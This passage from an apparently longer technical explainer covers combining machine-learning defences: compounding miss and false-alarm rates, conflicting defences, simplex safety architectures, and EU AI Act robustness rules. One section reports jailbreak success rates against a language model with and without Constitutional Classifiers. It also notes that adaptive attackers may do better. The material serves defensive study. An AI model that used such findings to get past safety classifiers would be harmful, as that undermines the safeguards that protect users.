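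The formula that covers both cases is:

share that passes all three = (share that passes layer 1) × (share of those that passes layer 2) × (share of those that passes layer 3)

Most published detection rates describe a defence tested alone, so they don't measure how often it misses attacks that have already passed the other layers. Even a modest overlap in what the layers miss greatly raises the combined miss rate. Suppose three layers each miss 20% of attacks when tested alone. If their misses were independent, 0.8% of attacks would pass all three. If instead the same 10% of attacks pass every layer, and each layer misses a random ninth of the rest, 10.1% get through, about thirteen times as many.

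In NIC, for example, one internal check caught 63% of the images produced by an attack that changes a few pixels a lot, and the other caught 98%. If the checks missed images independently, 0.7% would go undetected. The combined detector missed 2%, no better than the stronger check alone. However, NIC combines the two results in a more complicated way than raising an alarm whenever either check does.

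Similar defences are especially likely to fail together. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested a family of purifiers that each gave meaningful protection against ordinary PGD. A single attack designed around one purifier also worked against the others, and it outperformed several attacks designed for diffusion purifiers. Multiplying the miss rates of two of these purifiers would therefore give the wrong miss rate for the two used in series.

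An informed attacker makes it even more likely that the layers will miss the same inputs, because the attacker searches for inputs that pass every layer. Layers that measure unrelated things should make that search harder, but the only way to know how much harder is to attack the whole system at once.

False alarms also accumulate. If each of three layers flags 1% of normal inputs independently, the share flagged by at least one is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%. The owner can reduce this by requiring two layers to agree. With independent layers that each catch 80% of attacks, and 100 attacks among a million inputs, the results would be:

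| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one layer raises an alarm | 99 | 29,698 |
| At least two layers raise an alarm | 90 | 298 |

The two-layer rule misses nine more attacks but avoids more than 29,000 false alarms, which is worthwhile where a person has to review each alarm. Like the first calculation, this one assumes that the layers are independent. If fog sets off all three layers, requiring two to agree removes none of the resulting false alarms.

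### Defences that interfere with each other

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, describe two ways one defence can undermine another. A later defence may override changes that an earlier one made, or remove a weakness that the earlier one relies on. For example, some owners plant a hidden pattern in a network as a watermark to prove that they own it, and adversarial training tends to suppress such patterns.

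A common rule of thumb is that two defences combine well if they act at different stages, such as before and after training. Duddu and colleagues tested this rule on 30 combinations. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to compatible and conflicting combinations, was 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Their own method, which checks for the two kinds of conflict, reached 86%.

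Their survey covers training, privacy, fairness and ownership defences rather than hardware monitors, but hardware monitors can easily cause the same conflicts. SANAI writes its error-correcting check bits into the lowest bits of some weights. If the owner hashed those weights beforehand, the hash no longer matches and every hash check raises a false alarm. Computing the hash last avoids this. NeuroPots plants sensitive weights as bait, but later fine-tuning could make them less sensitive, so that an attacker no longer chooses them.

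**Filters and detectors.** A filter can remove the signal that a detector needs without correcting the classifier's answer. In the two-weight classifier example, the feature-squeezing detector compares each input with a copy rounded to whole numbers. It caught the adversarial input (0.6, 1.4) because the distance was 0.56, above the threshold of 0.4. If a filter first rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 0.45, the input becomes (0.45, 1.35), which scores −0.45 and still gets the wrong answer, "no". The detector's rounded copy is then (0, 1), which also gets "no", and the distance falls to 0.24, so the detector no longer flags the input.

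The same problem arises with audio. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out that purification developed for speech recognition can remove the evidence that a recording is fake. Such purification only has to preserve the words, but a deepfake detector may depend on faint traces of the process that generated the voice. The paper therefore proposes adjusting the strength of purification for each recording based on the detector's response.

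Running the detector on the original image avoids the loss, but a detector that reads activations then needs a separate run of the network on that image. If the owner uses filtered images instead, the detector has to be trained on the activations that normal images produce after filtering.

An exact checksum on a matrix multiplication raises constant alarms on an approximate chip, so the owner has to allow a tolerance. In the earlier matrix example, the second column of the product contains 22 and 50, which sum to 72. If the chip may overstate each product by up to a third, any sum from 72 to 96 could be normal. A fault that turns 22 into 30 gives a sum of 80 and can go undetected. A hash of the stored weights doesn't need a tolerance.

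The reference-image check by Köylü and colleagues relies on an intact network giving exactly the same output every time. A random purifier in front of the network changes the output on each run, so the check no longer works. Random defences also make an alarm harder to investigate, because a different answer on a rerun might come from a computing error or from different random numbers.

Engineers can store the random numbers a purifier uses for each answer and replay them later. They have to keep these records secret and draw fresh numbers for each new input, because the purifier protects far less against an attacker who knows the numbers in advance. Replay is impossible on analog chips, whose noise comes from the hardware.

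### Adversarial training combined with runtime defences

Räber and colleagues added their purification filter to eleven robust networks, and all eleven became less accurate. This goes against the usual assumption, which they also state, that purification should work independently of any robustness already trained into the classifier. A likely reason is that the networks already resisted most of the changes the filter could remove, but still depended on the image detail it destroyed.

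*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) examined a wider group of methods that do extra optimisation for each input while the network is in use. Some adjust the input before the network processes it, and others adjust the network's parameters or activations. Designers often add these methods to a network that has already had adversarial training, so the useful comparison is with that same network without them.

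According to the summary in *Robust Feature Inference* (2023), most of the methods had weakened the attack used to test them instead of strengthening the network, so their robustness was overestimated. They were not really competitive with ordinary trained defences. They also multiplied the computation for each input by at least 2, and in one case by 500. A network that normally takes 25.5 milliseconds per image would therefore take between 51 milliseconds and almost 13 seconds.

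Rejection has a better record than filtering, since Chen and colleagues' consistency rule added nine points to the score of an adversarially trained network. The rule can refuse an uncertain input, whereas a filter has to produce an input that the network labels correctly. This evidence comes from a handful of experiments on image classifiers, so an owner should test any pair of defences before relying on it. Adversarial training may also make a network less tolerant of faults, which is a reason to combine it with a lightweight check on the weights.

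### Classifiers around a language model

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but some users look for jailbreaks, prompts that get past the refusals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added two classifiers to a safety-trained model. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the output classifier reads the answer as the main model produces it and can stop it partway through. They trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden content.

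In Anthropic's test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the safety-trained model alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. If the prompts that succeeded with the classifiers also succeeded without them, the classifiers missed about one in twenty of the jailbreaks that got past the safety training. The layering formula uses this conditional rate, but few studies of image defences report it.

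The classifiers increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The added refusals come to about 3,800 per million requests, and most of these requests were presumably harmless. Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The 4.4% was measured on a fixed set of prompts, so people who keep adapting their prompts to the classifiers may succeed more often.

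### What to do after an alarm

The right response depends on the cause, which the alarm may not identify. On a server with time to spare, the operator can narrow it down in order of expense:

1. Compare the weights with their hash. If they differ, reload them from a trusted copy and treat every answer since the last successful check as doubtful.
2. If the hash matches, run the same input again with the same random numbers. A different answer points to a momentary computing error, and a third run can settle which answer to keep.
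3. If the answer is the same, run the input on another processor. A different answer there suggests a permanent defect, and the operator should take the faulty processor out of service.
4. If the answer is still the same, the cause is probably in the input, or the alarm was false. The operator can reject the input, ask for another image or pass the case to a person.

The hash has to come first because a rerun can't expose an altered weight.

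Rejecting an input works where "no answer" is acceptable. A phone that rejects a face can ask for a passcode, and a web service can refuse an upload. Human review works when the decision can wait a few minutes. A car moving at 15 metres per second covers 1.8 kilometres during a two-minute review, so it needs a response it can carry out immediately, and people can investigate later.

### The simplex architecture

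The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe its three parts in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. A high-performance controller, which here includes a neural network, normally runs the machine, but nobody has to trust it. A safe controller can do much less, perhaps only brake, but is simple enough for engineers to analyse. A safety monitor switches control between the two.

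The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car can travel 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch when an obstacle is within 24 metres. Slippery roads and slow brakes require a larger margin.

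This monitor measures the danger directly, without checking whether an image is adversarial or a weight has changed, so it can respond to an attack that passed every detector. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, an aircraft system for avoiding collisions with the ground, whose safe controller carries out a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

Nesti and colleagues built a simplex system on a small rover that drives along corridors. Two isolated sections share one computer. The untrusted section runs the neural network and is connected to the internet. The safe section controls the motors and has no internet access. It measures distance with LiDAR, a laser sensor, and receives nothing from the camera, so an altered picture can't distort its measurements.

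As the rover approaches an obstacle, the safe section limits the rover's speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second. At the closest distance, the safe section stops the rover, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within 100 milliseconds. The software that separates the two sections can also shut down a compromised section and restore a trusted backup.

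In a car, the safe controller may stop too often. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues (2026) simulated a car with a LiDAR obstacle detector. Geometry guarantees that this detector finds any obstacle above a certain height, which increases with distance. The guarantee sets a maximum safe speed. They made the main network miss a parked obstacle and ran each test ten times.

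| Controller | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | Collided in every run | Finished every route |
| With LiDAR safety controller | No collisions, always stopped | Finished 10% of routes |
| With LiDAR and lane information | No collisions, always stopped | Finished 70% of routes |

For an obstacle beside the lane, the basic safety controller usually made an unnecessary emergency stop. With lane information, it could usually release the throttle instead. That information comes from the untrusted network, which safety controllers are normally not allowed to rely on. Bansal and colleagues prove that using it preserves the original guarantee, because that guarantee already assumed that obstacle detection was the only fault. If an attacker also misleads the lane detector, the guarantee no longer holds.

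The simulation counted every full stop as an unfinished route, so the safety controller may perform better in traffic than these results suggest. In a test with a different simulator, the safety layer gave the route planner the obstacle's location, and the car finished 29 of 39 routes by changing its path in time.

A LiDAR controller would not help with the altered stop sign, because LiDAR detects objects but can't read them, and a car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction meets no obstacle. A simplex system protects only against dangers that its monitor can measure independently.

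Researchers also disagree about how much the safe controller has to be trusted. In one approach, engineers verify it before release. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that verification. Broadly, the system accepts a new command only if a safe path is available afterwards, and otherwise follows the last path that passed the check. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. With these checks, engineers can use a more capable safe controller, but the machine needs enough computing power to run them in real time.

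The system also needs a rule for returning control to the neural network. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that the safe controller in the traditional design keeps control permanently after a switch. Their version can hand control back and retrain the neural controller during operation. The threshold for returning has to be stricter than the threshold for switching away, or a machine near the limit may alternate rapidly between the two controllers.

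### Attacks that aim to trigger alarms

An attacker can exploit any response to an alarm. For example, someone who wants to stop a service can look for inputs that reliably cause a rejection. This may be easier than causing a wrong answer, since tiny changes were enough to make the CCAT detector reject almost every handwritten digit.

An attacker can overload human reviewers with false alarms. At two minutes per alarm, a thousand suspicious uploads take an analyst 33 hours to review, and a real attack could sit unreviewed in the same queue. Attackers can also use weight checks to disrupt the service. If reloading a network takes ten seconds and an attacker can flip a bit every minute, the service is unavailable for a sixth of the time, even though the check catches every flip. The simulated car stopped for objects beside its lane, which suggests that someone could block traffic with a well-placed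 box without knowing anything about neural networks.

Milder responses to an alarm reduce the damage an attacker can do by triggering it. A car can slow down before it stops, as the rover did. A web service can limit how many reviews one account can trigger, and an operator whose network suffers repeated bit flips can move it to a machine that outside users don't share. If two detectors have to agree, an attacker has to trigger both. Each of these measures makes a genuine attack slightly more likely to succeed, so the owner has to decide whether a wrong answer or an interruption would do more harm. A wrong answer may be worse for a content filter, but in a hospital system an interruption could be just as dangerous.

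### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some owners to consider both faults and attacks. Its main technical rules apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as safety components in transport infrastructure, robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts job applications.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must:

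- reach an appropriate level of all three and perform consistently throughout their life, with accuracy levels stated in the instructions for use;
- be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for which the article suggests redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans;
- resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance, with measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as adversarial examples and data poisoning.

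*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that researchers commonly separate natural robustness, for example to data unlike the training set, from adversarial robustness. Article 15 of the Act similarly puts faults under robustness and adversarial examples under cybersecurity. It names no particular defence and sets no perturbation budget, detection rate or false-alarm rate. Its wording on fail-safe plans fits a simplex controller well but doesn't require one.

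As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The stated reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

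The amendment removed machinery from the products that Article 15 covers directly, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. Aviation regulators must take the high-risk requirements into account when they write their own rules. Cars also have separate approval rules, so Article 15 would not directly govern the stop-sign camera.

Companies have little detailed guidance so far. A system that follows an official harmonised standard counts as complying with the matching requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Until the others are published, each company must decide for itself what "appropriate" robustness means.

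One amendment that took effect on 2 December 2026 does mention runtime defences. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, including systems that foreseeably do so and lack adequate safeguards. Its explanatory text lists refusal training alongside prompt guardrails, content classifiers and filters that run during use. Under that text, safeguards should demonstrably prevent such output or reduce it enough, allowing for foreseeable attempts to circumvent them.

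Aircraft, trains and cars also have to meet older safety standards, such as DO-178C for aviation software, EN 50128 for railways and ISO 26262 for cars. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from companies including Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF, explains why neural networks fit these standards poorly. Conventional software follows instructions that an assessor can inspect, while a network's behaviour depends mainly on its training data, and training is partly random. The white paper excludes cybersecurity, so a company that solved all the problems it describes would still have to deal with adversarial inputs separately.
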